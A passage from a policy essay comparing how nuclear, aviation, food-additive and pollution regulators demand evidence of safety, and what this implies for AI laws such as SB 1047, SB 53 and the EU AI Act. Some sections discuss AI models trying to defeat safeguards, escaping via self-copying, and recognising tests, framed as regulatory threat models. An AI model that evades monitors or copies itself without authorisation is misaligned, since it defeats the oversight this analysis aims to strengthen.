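| Prompt death of an average person within a mile | 1 in 2 million | 5 |

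Core damage is somewhat broader than a meltdown, because fuel can release radioactive material before it melts. That difference cannot explain a factor of a thousand. In its 1983 trial goals, the NRC applied the same figure of one in 10,000 to a large-scale core melt.

Russell's figure of one in 10 million is closer to what designers of new reactors predict. Siu and colleagues give estimates for new designs from one in 500,000 to one in 25 million per reactor-year, which puts Russell's figure near the safer end. These are calculated results, not requirements. When the industry set itself a goal of one in 100,000 for new designs, the Commission praised the commitment but declined to make it a rule, according to the NRC's history. The other figure attributed to Russell, one in a million, matches the old proposal for large releases.

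The NRC's figures also apply to each reactor separately, unlike Russell's limit on extinction, which covers all AI systems together. A hundred reactors that each just met the core damage benchmark would together average one core damage accident per century. Siu and colleagues estimate the actual risk of such an accident across the whole US fleet at about one in 200 a year.

Russell's case for a very strict limit on extinction risk doesn't depend on the meltdown figure, since core damage may kill nobody if the containment building holds. But existing nuclear practice is a weaker precedent for his numbers than he suggests. A regulator that asked AI developers to demonstrate a risk of one in 100 million a year would be setting a limit 10,000 times lower than the NRC's core damage benchmark, for a technology that engineers understand far less well.

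### How the estimates fared

PRA has been most accurate about individual parts. Siu and colleagues report that, for the components the NRC studied, failure rates from operating records were generally consistent with those used in assessments. For whole safety systems, the records matched the assessments reasonably well for four of five types, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. Early assessments that relied on expert judgement for the frequency of initiating events overestimated it.

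The worst surprises came from causes that analysts had left out or barely considered. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged cables to many safety systems at once. WASH-1400, published the same year, included only a cursory analysis of that fire, and detailed fire models came later. Assessments also concentrated on reactors running at full power until around 1990, when a French study found that the risk during shutdown could, under some conditions, be comparable.

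At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection. A tsunami of about 14 metres then flooded a site designed to withstand less than six and disabled most of the backup power. Three reactor cores melted. Japanese risk assessments had focused on failures that begin inside the plant, so they gave little warning of this sequence.

Critics said afterwards that PRAs had failed to predict the accident and gave accident rates well below those in the historical record. In a report written to answer these criticisms, Siu and colleagues say that a PRA does not predict which accident will happen next, any more than the odds on a pair of dice predict the next roll. They also note that earlier assessments had identified floods and the complete loss of electrical power as serious dangers. In 1988 the NRC began requiring US plants to survive such a loss of power for a specified time, largely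 because of PRA findings.

This is a good defence of the method, but it does not help a regulator whose low risk estimate comes from an assessment that omits tsunamis.

It is harder to settle whether estimates from probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) match the historical record. In the studies that Siu and colleagues review, the observed worldwide rate of core damage ranges from about one in 10,000 to one in 500 per reactor-year. Recent PRAs for US plants give estimates from one in 250,000 to one in 10,000, averaging about one in 20,000.

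The United States record alone is compatible with the estimates. Three Mile Island was the only core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years of operation by the kind of reactor now used there. If the true rate were one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time would have been about 17%.

The worldwide record fits less well. One of the studies counts six damaged cores in about 15,400 reactor-years, whereas the average US rate would imply fewer than one. The three at Fukushima had a common cause, so counting them as one accident is fairer. That makes four accidents in total, but the chance of four or more at the US rate is still below 1%. American assessments from the 1990s gave a rate about twice as high, which would raise the chance to about 7%.

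Siu and colleagues object that such comparisons treat every reactor as interchangeable, although designs, sites and regulators differ and plants have improved over time. A worldwide average is indeed a poor guide to the risk at a particular modern plant, so the worldwide record cannot confirm the low estimates for modern plants either. Those estimates depend mainly on the quality of the analysis, and in most past assessments with an uncertainty range, the range spanned a factor of ten or more. These ranges usually covered uncertainty in the inputs but not mistakes in the model, ageing equipment or sabotage.

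### Why the fixed rules remain

A probabilistic risk assessment can omit something important, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not decide a case on the assessment's results alone. It calls this approach "risk-informed". Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, a company that wants to change a plant must also comply with existing regulations, preserve defence in depth and safety margins, and monitor the effects of the change.

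A containment building shows why this is sensible. Suppose a designer calculates that core damage will occur once in a million reactor-years and proposes to save money by leaving out the containment. If the designer has missed a cause and the true rate is one in 10,000, nothing would stop a release. A containment that fails one time in ten would cut the rate of releases to one in 100,000, whatever damaged the core. The NRC adopted that one-in-ten figure as an objective for a generation of new reactor designs, so that designers could not rely entirely on preventing accidents.

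Regulators can use PRA to relax rules as well as tighten them. Assessments showed that some equipment for controlling explosive gas would not help in the accidents that mattered most, so the NRC dropped or reduced the requirement for it at certain plants.

Recent American rules give risk analysis a larger role. The NRC (2026) published a new licensing framework, Part 53, on 30 March. It is optional, and *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the older frameworks remain available. The NRC's *Part 53* page says applicants can use PRA, another systematic risk evaluation, or both. The framework drops the single-failure criterion, an older rule that safety functions must survive the failure of any one component, but still requires applicants to consider defence in depth.

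Even the Part 53 rule does not reduce safety to one number. The Breakthrough Institute favours risk-based licensing, and its *Part 53* criticises the rule for giving no single definition of "safe enough" and for not turning the health objectives into law.

A presidential order to speed up licensing is prompting more changes. In September, gHale (2026) reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that the NRC wanted to use more risk-informed methods for both existing plants and new applicants. The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would amend the older frameworks and Part 53. The first major change to reactor rules that the NRC completed under the order was narrower. In October, gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that the change lets applicants use test data from government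 demonstration reactors, while the NRC still evaluates safety independently.

### Aircraft and the one-in-a-billion target

Aviation regulators set stricter targets for individual failures. American and European guidance for large airliners says that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The limits are looser for less serious failures, at one in 10 million for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few people, and one in 100,000 for a "major" one.

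The one-in-a-billion figure came from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the total equally among them, which gave each a limit of about one in a billion per hour. The target for the whole aircraft is still about one in 10 million per hour, which would allow five catastrophic accidents in 50 million flight hours.

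Aviation regulators also combine probabilities with a fixed rule. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, even if the manufacturer calculates that it is extraordinarily unlikely. The manufacturer has to show that a backup exists and that one cause will not disable both the main system and the backup.

### How regulators certify aircraft software

Software does not wear out like a metal part, whose rate of wear engineers can measure. If it contains a mistake, every copy fails in the same way whenever the conditions that trigger the mistake occur. Testing cannot establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion per hour, so regulators ask how the developer produced and checked the software instead of asking for a failure probability.

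The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, an American aviation standards body. It assigns software to one of five levels by how much harm its failure could cause. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, and people independent of the developers must check many of them. Level E, for software whose failure would not affect safety, has no objectives.

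Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also trace the code back to the requirements, so that reviewers can find functions that no requirement calls for. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can independently affect the result. Suppose software allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. Three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and one with each condition false while the other is true. A decision with ten conditions would need at least 11 tests, instead of the 1,024 required to try every combination.

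The DO-333 supplement lets developers use formal proof in place of some reviews and tests. Developers must show that the proof method is sound and justify its assumptions, and they still have to test the software on the real computer. Airbus replaced some of its software tests with proofs before DO-333 existed, when it developed the A380. No regulator requires formal proof for all critical software. Reaching Level A does not establish that software fails less than once in a billion hours.

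Careful development cannot correct a bad specification. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down if that sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. Two aircraft crashed after sensors gave false readings, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The software had done what its specification required, so a proof that it met the specification would not have prevented either crash.

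### Britain's limit on claims for software

British nuclear regulators accept failure probabilities for software, but they limit how low a probability a company can claim. They do not normally accept a claim of better than about one failure in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based system that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. International nuclear standards suggest a similar limit. The company must show that it developed the system well and must commission independent analysis and tests of the finished product.

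It is feasible to test a system against this limit. By the rule of three, about 30,000 realistic and independent tests without a failure would support it with 95% confidence. The limit also allows for mistakes in the specification, which tests based on that specification would miss.

A company that needs a lower overall risk has to add a different kind of protection. If a computer-based system fails once in 10,000 demands and a system without software fails once in 1,000, both would fail on the same demand once in 10 million, provided their failures are independent. More copies of the same software would not help, because they would contain the same errors. The Sizewell B reactor, which started up in 1995, has a computer-based protection system and a second one that uses no software. When British regulators assessed the French-designed EPR reactor about 15 years later, they objected to its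 heavy reliance on computers, and the designers added a backup that did not use them.

### What carries over to AI

The British limit would be one of the easiest of these practices to apply to AI. A regulator could assume that any AI-based monitor misses at least, say, one attempted escape in 100, however good its test results. A developer who needed a lower risk would have to add a safeguard that fails for different reasons, such as a physical limit on outgoing traffic. A second AI monitor built from the same model would count for little or nothing extra.

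The NRC's analysis of near misses would also transfer well to AI. When a plant has an incident, NRC staff calculate how likely core damage was, given what had failed. In the invented event tree, a plant that lost grid power and both generators would have about a one-in-seven chance of core damage. A regulator could require the same kind of calculation each time an AI agent gets past a safeguard, even when nothing worse happens. Over time, these calculations would show which safeguards came closest to failing.

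A PRA is credible largely because its analysts have failure records for thousands of similar pumps and valves. AI developers can collect comparable records for servers, filters and staff response times, but not for the parts of a neural network. They also cannot trace the network's weights to individual requirements, as DO-178C demands for code.

Reactors and airliners also change slowly, so their records stay relevant for much longer than an AI model's. An AI developer could keep the safeguards around its models stable and reuse the evidence about them, but would still have to check whether a more capable model could defeat those safeguards.

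An AI model might try to defeat its safeguards, which is the largest difference from the equipment in a nuclear plant. Most nuclear PRAs leave out deliberate attacks, because an attacker chooses the weakest point and can cause several failures at once. American regulators deal with attackers mainly through security rules, which specify the numbers, weapons and skills of the attackers that a plant must be able to resist. The regulators also test the plant's guards with mock assaults. For a control safety case, an AI regulator could similarly specify the skills, the access and the knowledge of the safeguards that the developer must assume the model has.

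## What happened to laws that allowed no risk at all

Nuclear law requires "adequate protection", which allows some risk. In 1958 the US Congress set a stricter rule for food additives, barring any found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the amount. The rule is known as the Delaney Clause, after Congressman James Delaney, who proposed it. It still covers food additives and colourings, but Congress removed pesticides from it in 1996 after years of trouble.

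### A ban because nobody knew a safe dose

The full rule, which Judge Mary Schroeder quotes in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), has two parts. The first allows the regulator to approve an additive only if the data establish that its proposed use will be safe. The company bears the burden of proof, and regulators take "safe" to mean a reasonable certainty of no harm. The second part, the Delaney Clause, bars regulators from treating an additive as safe once appropriate tests have shown that it causes cancer in people or animals. Regulators can use their judgement about what the tests show, but once they find that an additive causes cancer, they must refuse approval, whatever the dose, risk or benefit.

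Delaney was reacting to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) decision to allow small residues of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. He wanted the door to such approvals "slammed shut and locked". Scientists had told Congress that they could not determine a safe level for any carcinogen, so a total ban looked like the only safe choice.

In 1960 Congress applied the same rule to colour additives. Judge Williams recounts in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) that Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, defended it by arguing that "no one can tell us with any assurance at all" what dose of a carcinogen is safe. Flemming promised that the government would ask Congress for the power to set limits once there was a sound scientific basis for them.

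### More carcinogens and smaller traces

The ban steadily covered more substances as laboratories found more carcinogens, though its wording stayed the same. One reason was animal testing at high doses. If a chemical gives one rat in 1,000 a tumour, a test on 50 rats has only about a 5% chance of producing even one, so testers feed animals much larger doses than people consume. This makes a weak carcinogen detectable, but it reveals little about the risk from a normal diet. The cosmetics industry told Williams's court that scientists knew of only four human carcinogens in 1958. By 1978 they knew of 37, and of more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals.

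Chemists also learned to detect much smaller traces, in parts per billion rather than parts per million. The law defines an additive as almost anything that can be expected to become part of food, and every bottle sheds a few molecules into its contents. Better instruments could therefore lead to a harmless bottle being treated as a source of additives.

Congress made an exception for animal drugs in 1962, when farmers were giving cattle DES, a synthetic hormone that could cause cancer. The exception let them use such a drug if an approved test found no residue in the meat, so what counted as "no residue" depended on how sensitive the test was. The FDA tried to count residues as "no residue" if they were too small to pose a significant risk, but the Justice Department (1995) concluded that the agency could not do this when a test had detected them.

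The rule faced its hardest political test in 1977, when the FDA proposed to ban saccharin because rats that ate large amounts of it had developed bladder tumours. Saccharin was then the only low-calorie sweetener on the American market, and dieters and people with diabetes protested. Congress had made the rule absolute, but it suspended the ban within months, required a warning label instead, and repeatedly renewed the suspension. Researchers later found that the tumours came from a process specific to rats, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

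### Two dyes and the law of trifles

By the 1980s, scientists could estimate the risk from a small dose of a carcinogen, which Flemming had thought impossible. They usually measured tumours in animals at high doses and extrapolated to the lower doses that people receive. In 1985 the FDA began to accept carcinogens that posed a minimal risk, a change that the Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) described as overturning more than 25 years of interpretation.

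The following year the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red one. If all 240 million Americans at the time had faced the orange dye's risk, the chance that any of them would ever get cancer from it would have been about one in 80.

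The FDA relied on the de minimis doctrine, the legal principle that trifles can be ignored. It proposed to treat any lifetime risk below one in a million as trivial. According to industry figures, a person runs that risk by eating one peanut every 250 days, if the peanuts contain the permitted level of a natural toxin. American courts normally assume that a regulator may ignore trifles unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid".

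The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and the appeals court ruled in its favour in 1987. Williams agreed that the risks were trivial but concluded, "with some reluctance", that Congress had been extraordinarily rigid. Congress had told the FDA to weigh exposure and other factors for every other hazard of a dye, but its rule on cancer allowed no such weighing. The court also rejected the FDA's argument that a dye with a trivial risk did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense.

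Williams saw three reasons why Congress might sensibly have chosen such a rule. The public was very frightened of cancer. Legislators thought colourings had little value, so very little would be lost by banning them. And if the rule turned out badly, the FDA could ask Congress to change it. Congress has never relaxed the rule for colourings.

The rule could also make people less safe. Suppose a cosmetics company cannot use a dye with a one in 20 million lifetime risk of cancer. It might switch to a dye that does not cause cancer but carries a one in ten million risk of death from some other toxic effect. The law allows the switch because only cancer triggers the absolute ban. Williams found no sign that anyone had warned Congress about this.

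### The pesticide paradox

Pesticides produced the same problem on a much larger scale. For raw crops, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks, even if the pesticide caused cancer. Processed food could contain the residue as long as its concentration did not exceed the limit for the raw crop. Above that limit, the residue counted as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied.

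Suppose two pesticides are both allowed on grapes at two parts per million (the figures here are invented). Drying the grapes raises the first to eight parts per million in raisins but breaks down the second. If both cause cancer in rats, the law bars the first and allows the second, even if the second is ten times more potent and people eat far more grapes than raisins. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences study, which Schroeder cites, called this the "Delaney Paradox".

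The rule also tended to favour old pesticides over new ones. The EPA had approved many older products before anyone had tested them thoroughly for cancer, and those approvals stayed in force until it revoked them. A new product had to pass modern tests first. The EPA could therefore refuse to approve a pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers kept using a more dangerous older one. Osteen, in *Pesticide Regulation Issues*, traces the problem to a rule that considers one product's risk and forbids any comparison with the alternatives.

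In 1988 the EPA tried to solve this with a de minimis policy of its own. It found that four approved pesticides caused cancer but left them in use because it considered the risk negligible. According to the GAO, the congressional audit office, that generally meant a lifetime risk of at most one in a million. Schroeder's court ruled against the EPA in July 1992. She acknowledged the criticism of the law but held that only Congress could change it.

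The ruling also threatened fresh produce, because the EPA had a policy of cancelling a pesticide's approval for raw crops if it could not approve the residue in processed food. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that one of the four pesticides, benomyl, was used on about 40 Californian crops that went for processing. A spokesman for the state's farm bureau thought farmers could probably find substitutes for these four, but said they were nervous about which pesticides would be next.

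In 1996, Congress replaced the rule for pesticides by passing the Food Quality Protection Act. Pesticide residues no longer count as food additives. For both raw and processed food, the EPA must find "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from all of a person's exposure to the pesticide, including through drinking water and use at home. It must normally add a tenfold safety margin for children. Congress gave the agency ten years to review every existing limit.

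The new standard is looser than the old zero-risk rule for processed food but stricter than the old balancing test for raw crops, and it applies to old pesticides as well as new ones. It is also the standard in the first half of the 1958 rule, which requires the company to show safety but not zero risk.

### "Safe" at work and in the air

Regulators and campaigners sometimes read an absolute ban into laws on workplaces and air pollution, though Congress had not written one. They reasoned that if no dose of a carcinogen is known to be harmless, the only safe dose is zero.

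In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses, but OSHA had no direct evidence of harm at ten parts per million. Its policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit industry could afford.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA first had to find a significant risk. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of death clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in 1,000 chance significant. A fifth justice agreed with the outcome for a different reason.

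Stevens also placed the burden of proof on OSHA, which probably mattered more than his definition of "safe". An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. That is about one in 90,000 a year, or one in 2,000 over a 45-year working life, half the level that Stevens thought a reasonable person might call significant. OSHA then did a full risk assessment, which supported the limit it had originally sought, one part per million. It adopted that limit in 1987, after workers had waited nine years for it.

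The Clean Air Act of 1970 told the EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and limit each one with "an ample margin of safety". Over the next 20 years, the EPA listed only eight pollutants and regulated sources of seven, according to its *Residual risk report to Congress*. Listing a carcinogen seemed to commit the EPA to a limit of zero, which it estimated would end steelmaking, oil refining, and the generation of electricity from coal and nuclear power. That prospect probably made officials reluctant to list anything.

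For vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, the EPA required the best available pollution controls instead of setting a limit of zero. It expected the controls to cut emissions by 95%. Uncontrolled plants might have been causing up to 20 cancer cases a year among the 4.6 million people living nearby, so the expected cut would leave at most about one case a year. An environmental group sued for a limit of zero.

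Judge Bork (1987), in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, rejected both positions. He did not believe that Congress had meant to close whole industries without anyone mentioning it, but he objected that the EPA had never asked whether the remaining risk was acceptable. When a judge asked at the hearing about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the EPA's lawyer replied that the agency could set the limit at 99 if going lower cost far too much.

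Bork required two steps instead. The EPA must first decide what level is safe based only on health. "Safe" may include some risk, but if no level is acceptable, the limit must be zero. The EPA can then tighten the limit to provide the ample margin. It may consider cost and what technology can achieve only at this second step.

Congress rewrote the law in 1990 to speed up regulation. The EPA now sets standards for whole types of plant, based on what the best pollution controls achieve. *Upcoming EPA decisions on HAP residual risks* describes the next stage, in which the EPA assesses the remaining risk eight years after each standard and must require more if the margin of safety is not ample. According to the EPA, factories and other fixed sources were emitting about 1.5 million tons a year less of these pollutants by 2012. Other changes in the economy may explain some of that drop, but the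 law that began with achievable controls clearly reached far more polluters than the one that seemed to allow no risk.

### Absolute bans that work

The Supreme Court's benzene opinion mentions a much more successful ban. Muzaffer Aksoy, a physician who studied Turkish shoemakers, reported that leukaemia cases began to fall in 1974, after a 1969 ban on benzene as a solvent. The shoemakers had been breathing air with up to 650 parts per million of benzene. The ban covered one deliberate use of a chemical that was causing obvious harm, and other solvents could replace benzene.

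Leaded petrol is a similar case. The United States finished banning it for road vehicles in 1996, about 20 years after cars that ran on unleaded fuel went on sale. Even this ban allows some lead, because fuel with up to 0.05 grams per gallon still counts as unleaded. Since that limit is fixed, legal fuel does not become illegal when instruments get better at detecting lead.

| Rule | What it forbids | Was there a substitute? | Result |
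|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene solvent ban, 1969 | A deliberate use | Yes | Fewer reported leukaemia cases |
| Leaded petrol ban | Lead above a fixed trace | Yes | Still in force |
| Delaney Clause, colourings | Any dye that causes cancer in animals | Yes | Still in force, sometimes with no health benefit |
| Delaney Clause, saccharin | Any amount in food | No | Congress suspended the ban |
| Delaney Clause, pesticides | Residues that concentrate in processed food | Yes, but some were riskier | Congress replaced the rule |
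| Zero limit on carcinogens in air | Any emission | Not for whole industries | The court rejected it |

The bans that lasted forbade actions people could choose not to take, and people had another way to get what they wanted. It also helps if inspectors can identify violations with a fixed test. The rules that broke down forbade any trace of a risk, so they prohibited more as science improved, and they gave no credit for reducing a large risk to a tiny one.

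Zero can also work as a goal. Three days after the vinyl chloride decision, the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's recommended level of zero for five known or probable carcinogens in drinking water, in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). Water companies have to meet separate limits, which take account of what treatment can achieve.

The Delaney Clause is still in force. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of the dye Red No. 3 for food and oral medicines. High doses of the dye had caused thyroid tumours in male rats, through a hormonal process that, according to the FDA (2025), does not occur in humans. The order in the Federal Register (2025) states that the dye meets the ordinary standard of reasonable certainty of no harm, but that the FDA must revoke the approval anyway. Food companies have until 15 January 2027 to change their recipes.

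Critics see Red No. 3 as proof that the rule is obsolete, and Coneski and Rainer (2025) want Congress to clarify it so that the FDA can use all the relevant science. The ban probably does nothing for human health, but it costs manufacturers little because they have other red dyes. The decision was also easy. Opponents asked for a scientific advisory committee, and the FDA refused because nobody seriously disputed the result in rats. Because the law forbids weighing risks against benefits, companies cannot lobby for a favourable assessment of them.

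Even so, the FDA did not apply the rule automatically. By 1990 it had concluded that Red No. 3 caused cancer in rats and had ended the dye's approval for cosmetics, but it left the approval for food in place. Companies could keep using the dye in sweets, though not in lipstick, for another 35 years, until the FDA acted on a petition from campaigners.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Delaney Clause differs from a demand for proof because it applies only after tests have shown that a substance causes cancer. A demand for proof would keep an AI system off the market until the developer supplied the proof. The Clean Air Act nearly contained a provision closer to such a demand. Bork describes a 1970 Senate bill that would have banned every hazardous emission unless the evidence showed it to be harmless. Congress dropped that provision, which itself required only a preponderance of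 the evidence, meaning that harmlessness was more likely than not.

The risks also differ in size. The one-in-ten chance of extinction that some AI company leaders have suggested is 900,000 times the estimate for the riskier of the two dyes. Even if they are overestimating the danger a thousandfold, the risk is still 900 times the dye's. Williams thought the ban on the dyes made little sense because government scientists had shown that the risk was trivial. No one has shown this for AI, so the dye ban is a poor argument against strict rules on catastrophic risks.

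Russell's limit is close to the threshold the FDA wanted. An extinction risk of one in 100 million a year gives each person about a one in 1.3 million chance of dying that way over a 75-year life. The FDA would have treated a cancer risk of that size as trivial. Extinction is much worse than the same number of separate deaths, which is a good reason for a stricter limit.

AI regulators today are more like Flemming in 1960 than the FDA in 1986, because they cannot measure the risk. Flemming's reason for a ban was that nobody could say what dose was safe. That was a respectable argument until scientists learned to estimate small risks, but the law stayed the same after that. A strict rule for AI could avoid this problem by letting the regulator relax it when a developer produces a credible estimate of the risk, instead of leaving every correction to the legislature.

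A de minimis exception would not help a developer who has no such estimate, because the developer would have to show that the risk is small. The FDA, for example, could call the dyes' risks trivial only after long animal tests and two separate risk assessments.

The comparison with Delaney is much closer for milder red lines. Suppose a law barred any chatbot that had ever defamed someone or claimed to be human. With enough attempts, skilled testers would probably find a prompt that made almost any chatbot do so. The ban would cover more chatbots as testers improved, even if chatbots were becoming safer, just as the Delaney Clause covered more substances as chemists' methods improved. A limit such as one violation in a million conversations would avoid this problem.

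Air and colleagues' copying tests are a sensible way to find a dangerous skill in an AI model, just as giving rats a high dose is a sensible way to find a carcinogen. But a law that banned every model that succeeded in these tests would treat the laboratory result as if it were the risk in use. It would ban a model even if the developer kept it on a server it could not escape from.

The pesticide paradox applies only partly to AI. If new models needed a proof and existing ones did not, companies might keep using older models with weaker safeguards. But older models are usually less capable, so they may be safer when the danger grows with capability. A regulator would have to compare the risks of old and new models, and the Delaney Clause never allowed that kind of comparison.

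The cases of saccharin and the air pollutants are the strongest warning for supporters of proof. General-purpose AI is worth far more to its users than a shade of lipstick, and no developer can yet prove that a large language model will respect a red line. If a law required such proof, legislators might suspend it, as they did for saccharin, or officials might avoid the findings that would trigger it. Either way, the public could be less protected than under a standard that developers could meet. The danger is smaller if developers can satisfy the rule another way, for instance by proving that the software around a model blocks unauthorised connections.

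The vinyl chloride case also shows the danger of requiring developers only to use the best safeguards available. Nobody then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and those safeguards may not be good enough. Bork's first step would correct this by making the regulator set the acceptable risk without considering what developers can achieve. Waiting eight years to assess residual risk may be tolerable for pollutants that cause cancer over decades, but an AI agent could copy itself to another machine in an afternoon, so a regulator would need to assess that risk before deployment.

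## What AI laws and proposals now require

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires a developer to prove mathematically that a system will respect a red line, and few set a numerical limit on failures. Lawmakers have instead relied on words such as "reasonable", "acceptable" and "imminent". How much evidence a developer needs depends on those words and on whether the developer or the government bears the burden of proof.

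### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

In 2024, California came close to requiring evidence of safety before release with a bill, SB 1047, that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. An early version required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Opponents claimed that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* points out that the bill ruled out this reading. The bill stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

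American nuclear regulators use almost the same phrase and still license reactors, but California had no detailed engineering rules for AI that could define the phrase.

In August 2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* cites a report that many of the amendments followed suggestions from Anthropic. The new wording shifted the standard from how confident a developer can be in the result to how the developer behaves. A developer might run every test its competitors run and find nothing alarming, but be unable to tell whether the model recognised the tests. It may then have taken reasonable care without having reasonable assurance that the model is safe.

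The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) kept a separate ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Developers would also have had to assess the risk that their safety protocol was insufficient, which amounts to stating the residual risk, but the bill set no limit on that risk.

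California's attorney general would have had to sue to enforce SB 1047. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, developers would have faced civil penalties under the amended bill only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider how its protocol compared with those of its competitors. That would have helped a careless company whose competitors were also careless, much as a rule requiring only the best available pollution controls can leave too much pollution.

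Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### Laws that require disclosure

A year later California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law sets no safety standard for release, so if a company's framework openly accepted a one in 100 chance of catastrophe each year, releasing a model with that risk would not in itself be a violation.

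*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should implement SB 53, defends this approach as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The study treats the law as a way to gather evidence for stricter rules later.

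The amount of evidence California gets will depend on choices it is still making, including how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, wrote that developers should have to give more detail about their tests.

Experts at the December 2025 meeting in London similarly recommended that a primary job for regulators should be to measure whether companies follow their own published safety policies, according to The Future Society. This is practical, because an inspector can compare what a company promised with what it did. But that comparison doesn't show whether the promises were strict enough.

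In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Europe's prohibitions and "acceptable" risk

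Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain practices, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. A company cannot defend a prohibited practice by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks, and the fine can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. Yet Article 5 does not require the company to show in advance that its system will stay within the law. The authorities have to establish a violation, which for some practices includes showing actual or likely harm. The ban on manipulative techniques, for example, applies only where they cause significant harm or are "reasonably likely" to.

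Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires evidence before the sale of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must reduce the residual risk until it is "judged to be acceptable" and test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This is unusually clear support for statistical evidence, although the provider generally chooses the thresholds. The EU has postponed these requirements, the first of which will apply from December 2027.

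The Act therefore requires more evidence in advance for a recruitment tool than for the practices it bans completely. That makes sense for a ban on use, since a developer cannot prove what a customer will do. It would be a poor model for a red line on behaviour, such as an AI system copying itself without authorisation, because the developer can gather evidence before release and the harm may be irreversible.

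In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that companies with the most capable general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must decide what would make each major risk, including losing control of a model, acceptable. They must define measurable tiers for each risk, based mainly on what the model can do, and add a safety margin for the limitations of their tests and safeguards. They may go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable.

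This comes close to requiring a safety case. But the code lets companies state risk estimates in words instead of numbers, so a European regulator may face the same difficulty as a reader of Anthropic's "very low". Companies also write their own acceptance criteria, though the European Commission can challenge those criteria and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

### China's 90% rule

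China bans generative AI services from producing several kinds of content, such as incitement to subvert the state. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* states that Chinese providers must demonstrate that their models "will not produce prohibited content". The national testing standard is much more lenient. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 2025, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to contain none of 31 listed risks.

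Testers use questions that can provoke risky answers, and they judge the model's raw output, before any filter removes part of it. A 10% failure rate therefore does not mean that users see prohibited content in one answer out of ten.

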